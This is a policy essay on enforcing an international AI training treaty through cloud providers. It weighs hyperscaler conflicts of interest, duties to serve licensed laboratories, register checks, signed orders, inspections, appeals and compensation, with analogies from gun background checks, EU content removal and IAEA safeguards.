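Google trains the Gemini models, Amazon trains Nova and Microsoft has models of its own. All three also invest in independent developers. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake it valued at around $135 billion. A month later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. Court filings that became public in March 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Later funding rounds have probably changed these percentages.

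Ramzanali describes the hyperscalers' parent companies as their cloud customers' suppliers, customers, competitors and investors. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. They found that such deals could give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that others do not have, and could make it harder for the AI developer to switch cloud providers.

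Licence checks would extend this access to laboratories in which the hyperscaler has no stake. A hyperscaler that asks about ownership, the planned use and the size of a run learns roughly when a competitor will finish its next model and how much the competitor is spending. It could use that information to time its own release or decide which of the laboratory's investors to approach, possibly without the laboratory ever finding out.

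A hyperscaler could damage a rival as much by delaying a licence check as by refusing service. The CMA found that Microsoft, itself a hyperscaler, kept supplying software to its rivals but on worse terms. This does not show that a hyperscaler would misuse a public duty, and nobody has shown that a hyperscaler has refused computing power to an AI developer in order to weaken that developer.

Statistics would rarely prove that a cloud firm refused laboratories because they were competitors. Suppose a large cloud firm refuses three of ten laboratories that compete with it and one of ten that do not. If four refusals fell at random among the 20 laboratories, three or more would land on competitors 29 per cent of the time. Because there would be only a few dozen frontier customers a year, an investigator would usually need emails or meeting minutes to prove the motive.

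A conflict of interest can also make a provider too lenient. As a part-owner of Anthropic, Amazon would have a financial reason to overlook an expired licence there, and Google would have a stronger one to overlook a fault in its own paperwork. Investors are not always lenient, however. In June 2026 Amazon told the US government about a weakness in Anthropic's Fable model, although it may also have had a competitive reason to do so, since it sells models that compete with Fable.

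### Would refusing a rival pay?

The usual reply is that refusing customers costs the hyperscaler money, and there is some good evidence that hyperscalers serve their rivals when the contracts are big enough. In November 2025 AWS signed a $38 billion contract with OpenAI, a competitor of both Amazon and Anthropic. The same month Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest cloud partner.

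A provider would lose much less by refusing a small laboratory, perhaps the $12 million margin in the earlier example of a $60 million run. If the provider owned 10 per cent of another developer worth $1 trillion, the refusal would make up that loss by raising the developer's value by $120 million, or 0.012 per cent. The provider might lose nothing if another customer were waiting for the same chips. Haranas links to a report that Amazon's chief executive expected demand for AI computing to exceed the company's capacity through 2027.

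But one refusal would seldom raise a competitor's value even that much. The laboratory could go to another provider, which would earn the $12 million instead. If the laboratory failed, every other AI developer would benefit, including those in which the hyperscaler owns nothing. Refusing a rival therefore makes commercial sense mainly when the rival looks unusually threatening and has no other provider to turn to. A treaty could leave more rivals without an alternative, because it would rule out every provider that could not or would not check licences.

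The reply about lost revenue is therefore persuasive for large customers but weaker for small ones. It doesn't address the concern about confidential plans, because a hyperscaler can accept a rival's money and still read its application.

### Official status and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set different limits on advanced AI chip exports for different groups of countries. The United States and 18 close partners would have faced few restrictions. Most other countries would have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, not counting small orders.

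A cloud company could avoid most of these limits by becoming a *universal validated end user*. It could then build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each shipment. To qualify, a company and its ultimate parent had to have their headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries. The company also had to meet strict security standards, report regularly on its chips, and satisfy these conditions:

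- at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power had to stay in the United States and the partner countries
- no more than 7 per cent could be in any one other country
- an American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States

These terms suited Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already had data centres all over the world, but put local providers in countries such as Malaysia at a serious disadvantage. A local provider could apply for a national version of the status, but that version limited the number of chips. Even a rich new entrant from a partner country would have struggled to build its first large data centre in India, because nearly all its computing power would have been in one country outside the favoured group.

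Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, called the rule misguided. An Oracle executive predicted that it would be "one of the most destructive" ever to hit the American technology industry. The European Commission objected that it treated some EU members worse than others. Even Microsoft, a likely beneficiary, asked the new Trump administration to remove the limits on friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on companies and the damage to relations with countries in the lower group.

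The rule never applied, so it provides no evidence on whether universal status would have entrenched the firms that held it. But it shows how eligibility terms written for security reasons can be easier for large existing firms to meet than for new ones, even if nobody intended that.

In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to recognise certain credit rating agencies, and many financial rules came to depend on their ratings. For decades the Commission recognised few newcomers and published no clear criteria. Congress opened up the process in 2006, and the number of recognised agencies grew to about ten, but S&P, Moody's and Fitch still account for more than 90 per cent of outstanding ratings. Official recognition was probably not the only reason, since investors also value a familiar name. Still, drafters of an AI treaty should not assume that they could easily undo a firm's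 early advantage later.

The gatekeeper status that Amazon and Microsoft received in Europe brings duties and no privileges, and Amazon is going to court to get rid of it. A treaty status that firms competed to obtain would deserve more suspicion. So would Microsoft's proposal for data-centre licences, because Microsoft would be likely to receive one. Microsoft may well be right about the safety benefits, but its support is weak evidence that the licences would be good for competition.

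### Does concentration make supervision easier?

Supporters of enforcement through cloud firms see market concentration as an advantage. With only three large providers, the authority could post inspectors at each and compare their records. Supporters can also fairly argue that breaking up the cloud market would make an AI treaty harder to enforce, at least if small providers hosted parts of the same training run.

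Punishing the three hyperscalers would be harder. Kirkwood describes how a global Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, health care, schools and police work. Suspending a hyperscaler's licence to operate data centres could do similar damage, so the hyperscaler might reasonably doubt that an authority would ever do it. The authority could make its threat more credible by limiting it to the right to host frontier training, which would leave hospitals and schools connected.

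The authority would also depend on the hyperscalers for information and expertise. If all three said that a new reporting rule was technically impossible, the authority would have few other firms to ask. Some competition would therefore help supervision, because a smaller provider that already did the required reporting could prove them wrong.

### A duty to serve licensed customers

A duty to serve would address refusals most directly. A compute provider would have to accept any customer that had a valid treaty licence, could pay, and wanted a run its machines could handle, unless the provider could show a listed reason for refusing.

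Ordinary competition law imposes such a duty only in narrow circumstances. Dahabshiil relied on competition law against Barclays and settled before trial. Under the EU Court of Justice's *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant firm that refuses another firm access to its facilities generally abuses its position only if the facilities are indispensable to the other firm and the refusal would eliminate all competition from that firm and has no objective justification. In 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the court relaxed the indispensability requirement for platforms developed for others to use. A public cloud looks more like such a platform than like a private facility. The US Supreme Court was sceptical of duties to deal with rivals in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A laboratory whose chips sat idle would be unwise to rely on any of these doctrines, so the treaty would need its own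 rule.

A duty only to accept customers would be easy to evade. A provider could charge the laboratory four times the usual price for chips or make it wait 18 months for them. British telecoms regulation suggests a better standard. In 2006 BT, the former telephone monopoly, set up a separate division called Openreach to run its local network. Openreach had to offer many of its services to BT's competitors at the same price, on the same timetable and through the same systems as it did to BT.

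For AI, a hyperscaler could keep a dated record of every request for a large cluster, including those from its own model developers, and explain any change in their order. It could still reserve some machines for itself if it did so before knowing who else wanted them. The duty should not force it to build a new data centre, and would need to let it hold a run briefly while the authority examined real evidence of danger.

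Providers plan data centres around long contracts with reliable customers, and some might build less if this remedy required them to reserve capacity for any licence holder. Limiting the duty to providers above a certain size would reduce that risk and avoid burdening new entrants.

### Separating the checking unit

A milder remedy would leave the hyperscaler free to develop AI but put its licence checks in a separate unit. The unit's staff would not report to the people who build or invest in models, and their pay would not depend on how well those models sold. They would tell the sales team only whether the customer had passed. Since no firm should approve itself, the licensing authority would check the hyperscaler's own runs and those of companies it part-owned.

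Openreach, BT's network division, shows the limits of this approach. In 2016, after ten years of functional separation, the regulator Ofcom found that BT could still influence Openreach's investment decisions in its own interest. In 2017, BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company but kept ownership of it. A checking unit would be smaller than a telephone network and easier to isolate, but its managers would still have reason to favour the cloud firm that owned it.

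Ramzanali goes further and recommends *structural separation*, along with neutrality rules and know-your-customer duties. Structural separation generally means that one company may not own both an essential network and businesses that depend on it. The strictest form would require Google to give up either its cloud or its Gemini models. That would remove the conflict of interest, but it could lose benefits such as Google's ability to design its chips and models together. States would be unlikely to agree to structural separation in an AI treaty, but they could more easily agree to a separate checking unit and leave break-ups to national competition law.

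### Limits on customer data

The treaty could forbid providers, whatever their corporate structure, to use information from licence checks for any other purpose. The EU's Digital Markets Act already contains a similar rule. Article 6(2) bars gatekeepers from using business users' non-public data to compete with them, and it should apply to AWS and Azure from June 2027. A laboratory that sells access to its models would probably count as a business user.

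Amazon has already faced this accusation in retail. In 2020 the European Commission alleged that Amazon used non-public data about independent sellers to help its own shop compete with them. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it made binding commitments to stop using the data this way. The Commission needed a long investigation and access to Amazon's records to reach its view, and a laboratory would have no such access. A ban on this use of customer data would therefore need logs showing which employees had opened a customer's file, and an outside auditor who could inspect them.

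Giving the provider less information would be safer still. If the authority had already examined the laboratory's owners and plans, the provider would need only the licence number, the permitted size of the run and the dates. These would still reveal something about a competitor's schedule, but far less than a full application would.

### Shared checks for small providers

Small providers could reduce their costs by sharing a checking service. If ten providers, each with revenue of $200 million, split the cost of a $20 million service equally, each would pay $2 million, or 1 per cent of its revenue instead of 10 per cent. Banks have done something similar since 2014 through a registry run by SWIFT, where a bank can file its know-your-customer documents once and many correspondent banks can consult them.

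A shared service would also spread any mistake to all ten providers, so it should supply facts, such as the result of a register search, and send corrections to every member at once. Hyperscalers should not own the service, because they would then see which customers their smaller rivals were about to sign.

The licensing authority could instead run the service itself and charge providers by the size of the runs they host. A hyperscaler would then pay more in total than a small provider, but about the same relative to the size of its training business. This would remove most of small providers' cost disadvantage, but it would not help a laboratory that passed every check and still could not find a provider willing to rent to it.

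## Ways to divide the decisions among states, firms and reviewers

Even with a duty to serve licensed customers, somebody has to decide the doubtful cases, such as whether a board member is on a blacklist or whether two jobs form one run. States could leave those decisions to the compute providers, keep them for themselves or share them out. There are four main arrangements:

- *Firm's judgement:* the provider decides whether a customer qualifies and acts on its own view.
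- *Register check:* the provider looks up the licence on a public register and refers every doubt to the licensing authority.
- *Signed order:* the provider refuses or stops a customer only when a public body sends it a signed order.
- *Public inspection:* public inspectors check the runs and stop them, and the provider only gives them access.

| | Firm's judgement | Register check | Signed order | Public inspection |
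|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The firm | The authority, through the register and its rulings on doubts | The authority, case by case | Inspectors and the authority they work for |
| Who gives reasons | The firm, if anyone does | The firm sends a code, and the authority explains its ruling | The authority, in the order | The authority |
| Who hears the appeal | The firm, then a court or outside reviewer if there is one | An independent reviewer | An independent reviewer or a court | An independent reviewer or a court |
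| Who pays for error | Usually the customer | The authority for a bad entry, the firm for misreading a good one | The authority, or the firm if it exceeds the order | The authority |
| Time to stop a dangerous run | Minutes | Minutes if it has no licence, otherwise hours | Preparing the order, plus about an hour | Minutes with inspectors on site, otherwise days |
| Public staff | About 5 | About 25 | About 40 | About 150 |

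The entries on payment assume a treaty that charges whoever made the mistake, except under the firm's judgement. The staff figures are rough estimates for 15 large data centres. They leave out the people who process licence applications, because every arrangement needs them.

Covering one position day and night takes about five people. For register checks, the authority might keep two officers on duty to answer providers, plus 15 engineers and lawyers for harder cases. Under signed orders, it would have to assess every suspicious run before anyone could stop it, so it might need four officers on duty and 20 specialists. Keeping two inspectors in each data centre day and night would take 150 people.

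Microsoft used its own judgement when it cut off Nayara, as did Google when it suspended Railway. Letting firms decide is the quickest arrangement and the cheapest for governments, but customers bear most of the harm from mistakes. The other three arrangements are already in use outside AI.

### Register checks at gun shops and airports

Before an American gun shop sells a weapon, it must ask a federal system whether the law bars the buyer from owning one. In most states the FBI searches the databases and decides, and the shop does not judge the buyer's record. The FBI completed more than 90 percent of its checks immediately in 2022, according to FBI data cited in the campaign group Everytown's *More than 90 percent of FBI background checks are completed immediately* (2024). The national system handled 25.05 million checks in 2025, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background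 Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*.

The FBI also makes mistakes. In 2023 it denied 116,587 sales and received 22,615 challenges, according to its *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024). It overturned 6,263 denials, which is 28 per cent of the challenges and about 5 per cent of the year's denials. It overturned a similar share of denials in 2014, according to NRA-ILA (2016), the NRA's lobbying arm. The most common reason for a reversal in 2023, at 27 per cent, was that fingerprints showed the buyer was not the person in the record. Another 22 per cent came from incomplete state records. Taking judgement away from the shop makes its refusals predictable, but their accuracy still depends on the records.

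Correcting the records is slow. Congress has given the FBI 60 days to decide a challenge, but the House Judiciary Committee's *Firearm Due Process Protection Act of 2025* (2025) objects that a buyer has no way to enforce that limit. In a separate statement in the same document, the senior Democrat, Jamie Raskin, reports that the FBI says it always meets the limit. It answers simple cases within 14 business days and the rest in 45 days on average. Forty-five days is half of a 90-day training run, but a licensing authority might be able to decide faster, because it might get only a few dozen challenges, while the FBI received 23,613 in 2024.

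Airlines, ferry companies and coach operators now do something similar for the European Union. Since 10 April 2026 they have had to query an EU database before carrying certain travellers, to see whether a single- or double-entry visa has an entry left. They receive a short code for each passenger, such as "OK" or "NOK EES", as shown in the *Carrier Interface Overview* from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases. Carriers that transport people without valid documents can face penalties, according to Passenger Terminal Today.

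Carriers still have to use some judgement despite the codes. After a "NOK", the carrier must check by hand and may ask the traveller for documents that prove an exemption, according to guidance from eu-LISA (2025). eu-LISA's *Carriers Working Group of 7 May 2026* (2026) describes a fault that will give some holders of multiple-entry visas a "NOT OK" answer until engineers activate a delayed update. Carriers should disregard that answer and inspect the visa. A month after the duty began, only 227 of the 1,248 carriers that wanted to use the web portal or mobile app had confirmed that they had trained their staff. An AI register would have far fewer users, but its designers should expect similar faults and set up a support unit that providers can call at any hour, like the one the EU has planned for carriers.

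### Signed orders against terrorist content

Under the European Union's regulation on terrorist content online, a public authority can order a hosting company to remove a post within one hour. The authority must sign the order electronically, identify the post, explain why it is terrorist content, and state how the company and the person who posted it can appeal. If the order contains an obvious error or leaves out information the company needs, the company can ask for clarification, and the hour starts only when the answer arrives. The company must keep the removed material for six months so that it can restore the post after a successful appeal.

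An AI treaty could adopt nearly all of this. An order to stop a training run would name the job, the licence and the breach, and the cloud provider would keep a locked copy of the partly trained model.

Germany's federal police issued 245 such orders in 2025, and companies carried out 243 of them, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's full report for that year. The police received objections to six orders and withdrew all six. This suggests objecting is worthwhile, though six cases are too few to estimate how often the police are wrong.

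The police also sent companies 29,792 informal requests that year, more than 120 for every order. Companies removed the material in 93 per cent of cases, although the requests are not binding. The police had sent 7,240 in 2023, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*. The number of orders fell by about half in a year because companies increasingly removed material after a request, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026).

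When a company acts on an informal request, it uses its own judgement, usually under its own terms of service, so the safeguards attached to an order do not apply. Under an AI treaty, officials could come to use such requests instead of signed orders. An official who needs a lawyer, an engineer and a signature to stop a run may find it easier to telephone a hyperscaler and express concern. The treaty should require the authority to log every such contact and send a copy to the customer. Otherwise, a provider's "voluntary" decision could replace an order that the customer might have challenged successfully.

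Legitimate services can be blocked when the public body does not examine requests first, as has happened in Italy. Its Piracy Shield system, run by the communications regulator AGCOM, lets copyright holders report web addresses that internet companies should then block within 30 minutes. The researcher Sommese describes this as giving unvetted blocking powers to private entities, and lists Google Drive among the legitimate services affected. In June 2025 researchers found more than 500 blocked websites that had nothing to do with streaming, according to Piracy Monitor's *Italy*. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield* reports that in 2024 site owners had five days to complain after AGCOM published a blocked address. But AGCOM does not disclose the full list, so an owner may not know what is causing the problem.

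In January 2026 AGCOM fined Cloudflare more than €14 million for not complying with one blocking order, according to Piracy Monitor. A hyperscaler that doubted an order to stop a laboratory's run might comply anyway to avoid a similar fine, so the official who signs the order must have examined the evidence.

### Public inspection of nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2025 its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors report to the agency and cannot shut down a reactor themselves. The agency's board of member states decides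 what to do.

Nuclear inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The 150 AI inspectors in the estimate above, each working 220 days a year, would spend 33,000 days watching 15 data centres, more than twice as many. Monthly three-day visits to each site by two inspectors would take only 1,080 working days a year, or about five full-time staff. But a 90-day training run would get only about three visits, and an unlicensed one could continue for weeks before anyone saw it.

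Inspection also depends on the host state. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran because of the military conflict. In June its head told the board that the agency had been unable to access the nuclear sites attacked in June 2025 for almost a year and had lost track of the material there (IAEA, 2026). By then it had resumed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant. In September Israel National News (*IAEA*, 2026) still reported virtually no access. A state that left an AI treaty could expel inspectors just as easily. The provider's own staff would remain, but they would probably have to obey that state.

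A treaty could combine these arrangements. Providers could use a register check to accept or refuse customers, since most cases would be simple. They would need a signed order to stop a run that the authority had already licensed, because a mistake would do so much damage. A few inspectors could make unannounced visits to check whether providers were hiding runs of their own. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues support part of this division. They want to keep verification separate from enforcement, so that a customer would not automatically lose access when a provider detects a violation.

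### The laboratory's appeal, day by day

Suppose the 60-person laboratory applies again to one of the two hyperscalers that refused it, this time under a register check. It wants 20,000 accelerators for 90 days, at the $1.2 million a day assumed earlier. The hyperscaler's software matches a board member to a name on the authority's list of people barred from licensed training.

| Time | What happens | Basis for the deadline |
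|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The laboratory sends its licence number. The provider finds a valid licence and a possible name match. | No deadline |
| Monday, 10:00 | The provider sends a refusal with the code for a name match, identifies the list entry, refers the case to the authority and reserves the chips. | Assumption: one hour, as for EU removal orders |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The laboratory sends the board member's passport. | Assumption: up to 48 hours, the EU's limit for requesting a check of a foreign order |
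| Wednesday, 10:00 | The list entry has no date of birth, so the authority asks the state that proposed it. Meanwhile it grants interim access. | Assumption: 24 hours, with no model |
| Friday, 10:00 | The state replies that the barred person is 20 years older. The authority rules for the laboratory and corrects the entry. | Assumption: 72 hours after the laboratory's answer, the EU's limit for deciding such a request |
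| Monday, 10:00 | The provider lifts the remaining limits. | Assumption: one working day, with no model |

All the deadlines here are assumptions. The EU's time limits show that legislators have thought such speeds workable for web pages, but a web page is easier to judge than a training run. Disputes over name matches are also among the easier ones to settle.

*Interim access* means limited service until the ruling. The laboratory could start training on Wednesday, but the provider would block any download of the model and keep the board member out of the system. Two days of training on this cluster would use about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than 3 per cent of the illustrative threshold. If the doubt were more serious, the authority could allow fewer chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could slow a customer's access while it waits for approval, much as a bank holds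 a transaction for review.

If the authority had ruled against the laboratory, interim access would have ended and an independent reviewer would have heard the appeal within perhaps two weeks. Because it ruled for the laboratory, it should also make sure the second hyperscaler does not repeat the mistake. In the United States, cleared gun buyers can apply to the FBI for a personal number that prevents false matches on later purchases. The licensing authority could give the board member a similar number in the register.

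### Compensation

The two days before interim access would cost the provider $2.4 million in rent on the reserved chips. The laboratory would lose about $100,000 in wages if its 60 employees cost $300,000 each a year. The authority caused the delay by publishing an entry without a date of birth, so it should cover both losses. If the entry had included the date and the provider had ignored it, the provider should bear its own loss and compensate the laboratory.

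American gun law offers much less. A buyer who wins in court can get an order that corrects the record or approves the sale, and the judge may also award legal fees, but the statute does not mention damages. A bill before Congress would make the award of fees automatic. The Congressional Budget Office expects this change to cost the federal government less than $500,000 over about ten years.

Compensation would cost more for AI, though probably not enough to threaten the treaty. Suppose providers host 40 runs of this size a year, worth $4.32 billion in total, and wrongful suspensions halt five of them for three days each. The idle chips would cost $18 million, which a levy of about 0.4 per cent on the runs would cover. If each halt lasted 21 days, the cost would rise to $126 million and the levy to 2.9 per cent. Paying claims from a common fund would also spare the laboratory from suing an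 international body that is probably immune from lawsuits.

The fund should pay for idle chips, wages and legal fees by a fixed formula. It should not cover lost profits, which are too speculative, since almost any laboratory could claim that its next model would have been worth billions. A provider that refused a competitor in bad faith should pay more than the formula amount, out of its own money.

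### If the authority does not answer

A cloud firm should keep an unlicensed training run stopped, even if the licensing authority is late to decide. In the US, by contrast, a gun shop may complete a sale if the FBI has not answered its background check request after three business days. The FBI keeps working on the case, and in 2023 it sent federal agents 3,139 late denials in which the buyer might already have had the gun. Agents can try to retrieve a gun, but nobody can reliably retrieve a model that its developer has copied.

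If every laboratory stayed blocked until the authority decided its case, the authority would have little reason to hurry. *Is The Background Check System Overwhelmed?*, in America's 1st Freedom, quotes a USA Today report that a surge in gun sales once led the FBI to stop processing thousands of appeals for a time. The default should depend on what the authority has already decided. If it has licensed the run and the only doubt concerns a name or an owner, the laboratory should get access when the deadline passes. If the provider has evidence that a licensed run has become dangerous, the run should stay paused and the case should go straight to the independent reviewer.

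A rule that approves requests by default when the reviewer misses a deadline also has to bind the cloud provider. Under American gun law, a dealer may sell if a background check is unresolved after three business days, but a nervous dealer can keep waiting. A hyperscaler could do the same unless the treaty also required it to serve the customer and protected it from penalties for doing so.

A smaller rule that would also help is to require an estimate of when a delayed decision will come, so that a laboratory can choose between keeping its chips and releasing them. Oregon State Police, which run that state's gun checks, must give the dealer such an estimate if they cannot decide within 30 minutes.

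### Conflicting orders from two states

One state may order a provider to stop a run while another orders it to honour the licence. The EU's rules on terrorist content address a similar conflict. When an authority sends an order to a company based in another member state, it must also send a copy to that state's authority, which has 72 hours to examine the order. The company obeys in the meantime. If the home authority finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order lapses and the company restores the post.

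Home authorities seem to use this power rarely. According to the European Commission (2024), six member states had issued at least 349 orders by the end of 2023, and nobody had requested a check. EDRi (2024), a network of digital rights groups, does not accept the lack of requests as a good sign. In 2025 the German police examined 28 foreign orders and disputed none. The orders may all have been sound, or 48 hours may be too short for most people to find a lawyer and request a check.

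An AI treaty could adopt the same sequence. The provider would pause the run when it received the first order, and the two authorities would have 72 hours to agree. If they could not, a panel set up by the treaty would decide. No member state could punish the provider for waiting until the authorities agreed or the panel ruled. Christakis proposes rapid coordination between authorities for sanctions that affect digital services, along with shared definitions and basic due process.

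None of this would bind a state outside the treaty. In November 2018 the Belgium-based payment network SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks while the United States was threatening sanctions, although the EU publicly regretted the suspension. A hyperscaler facing conflicting demands from a member and a powerful non-member would probably also obey whichever could hurt it more. The treaty could at least let the customer take its model to another licensed provider.

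### Evidence the customer cannot see

The EU regulation lets an authority keep a removal secret for public security, initially for up to six weeks. A fixed limit is a good idea because officials must then justify continued secrecy. But six weeks is nearly half of a 90-day run, and a laboratory would notice within minutes that its job had stopped. A treaty could let the authority withhold its reasons for five days (also an assumption), then require it to give the laboratory a summary or ask the reviewer for more time.

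The reviewer should see the whole file in any case. Britain and Canada also use *special advocates* in some security cases, who are lawyers with security clearance who read the secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns. They generally cannot discuss the evidence with that person after reading it, so an advocate might read that a board member met a foreign officer in Vienna and be unable to ask whether the board member was there. If neither a summary nor an advocate gives the laboratory a fair chance to answer, the authority should have to disclose more or drop that piece of evidence.

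### Could procedure defeat the treaty?

The strongest objection is that a determined developer could use the procedure to finish a dangerous run. If a laboratory got interim access and persuaded a court to extend it for 60 days, the cluster would perform about 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time, more than 80 per cent of the threshold. Even if the authority then won, the model would be nearly complete. A rich developer could also dispute every measurement and keep a staff of 25 too busy to look for other violations.

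The objection about delay is a good argument against letting unlicensed runs continue during an appeal. It is much weaker if those runs stay paused, because delay then hurts the developer rather than the public. Only runs that the authority had already examined and licensed would get interim access. That access would expire on a fixed date, and the model would stay locked on the provider's machines. The treaty could also allow only one appeal per suspension and require the developer to raise all its arguments at once.

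Interim access would still carry some risk, because the authority might have relied on false information when it licensed a training run, and two or three days of access near the end could be enough to finish it. The authority should be able to refuse interim access in such a case if it gives the reviewer specific evidence. National courts might also intervene whatever the treaty said, but they would have less reason to if an independent reviewer had already ruled within two weeks.

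The pause also protects the public but hurts honest developers, who would need a quick ruling more than a long hearing. Much of what protects the customer here would therefore also shorten the litigation that worries the treaty's supporters.
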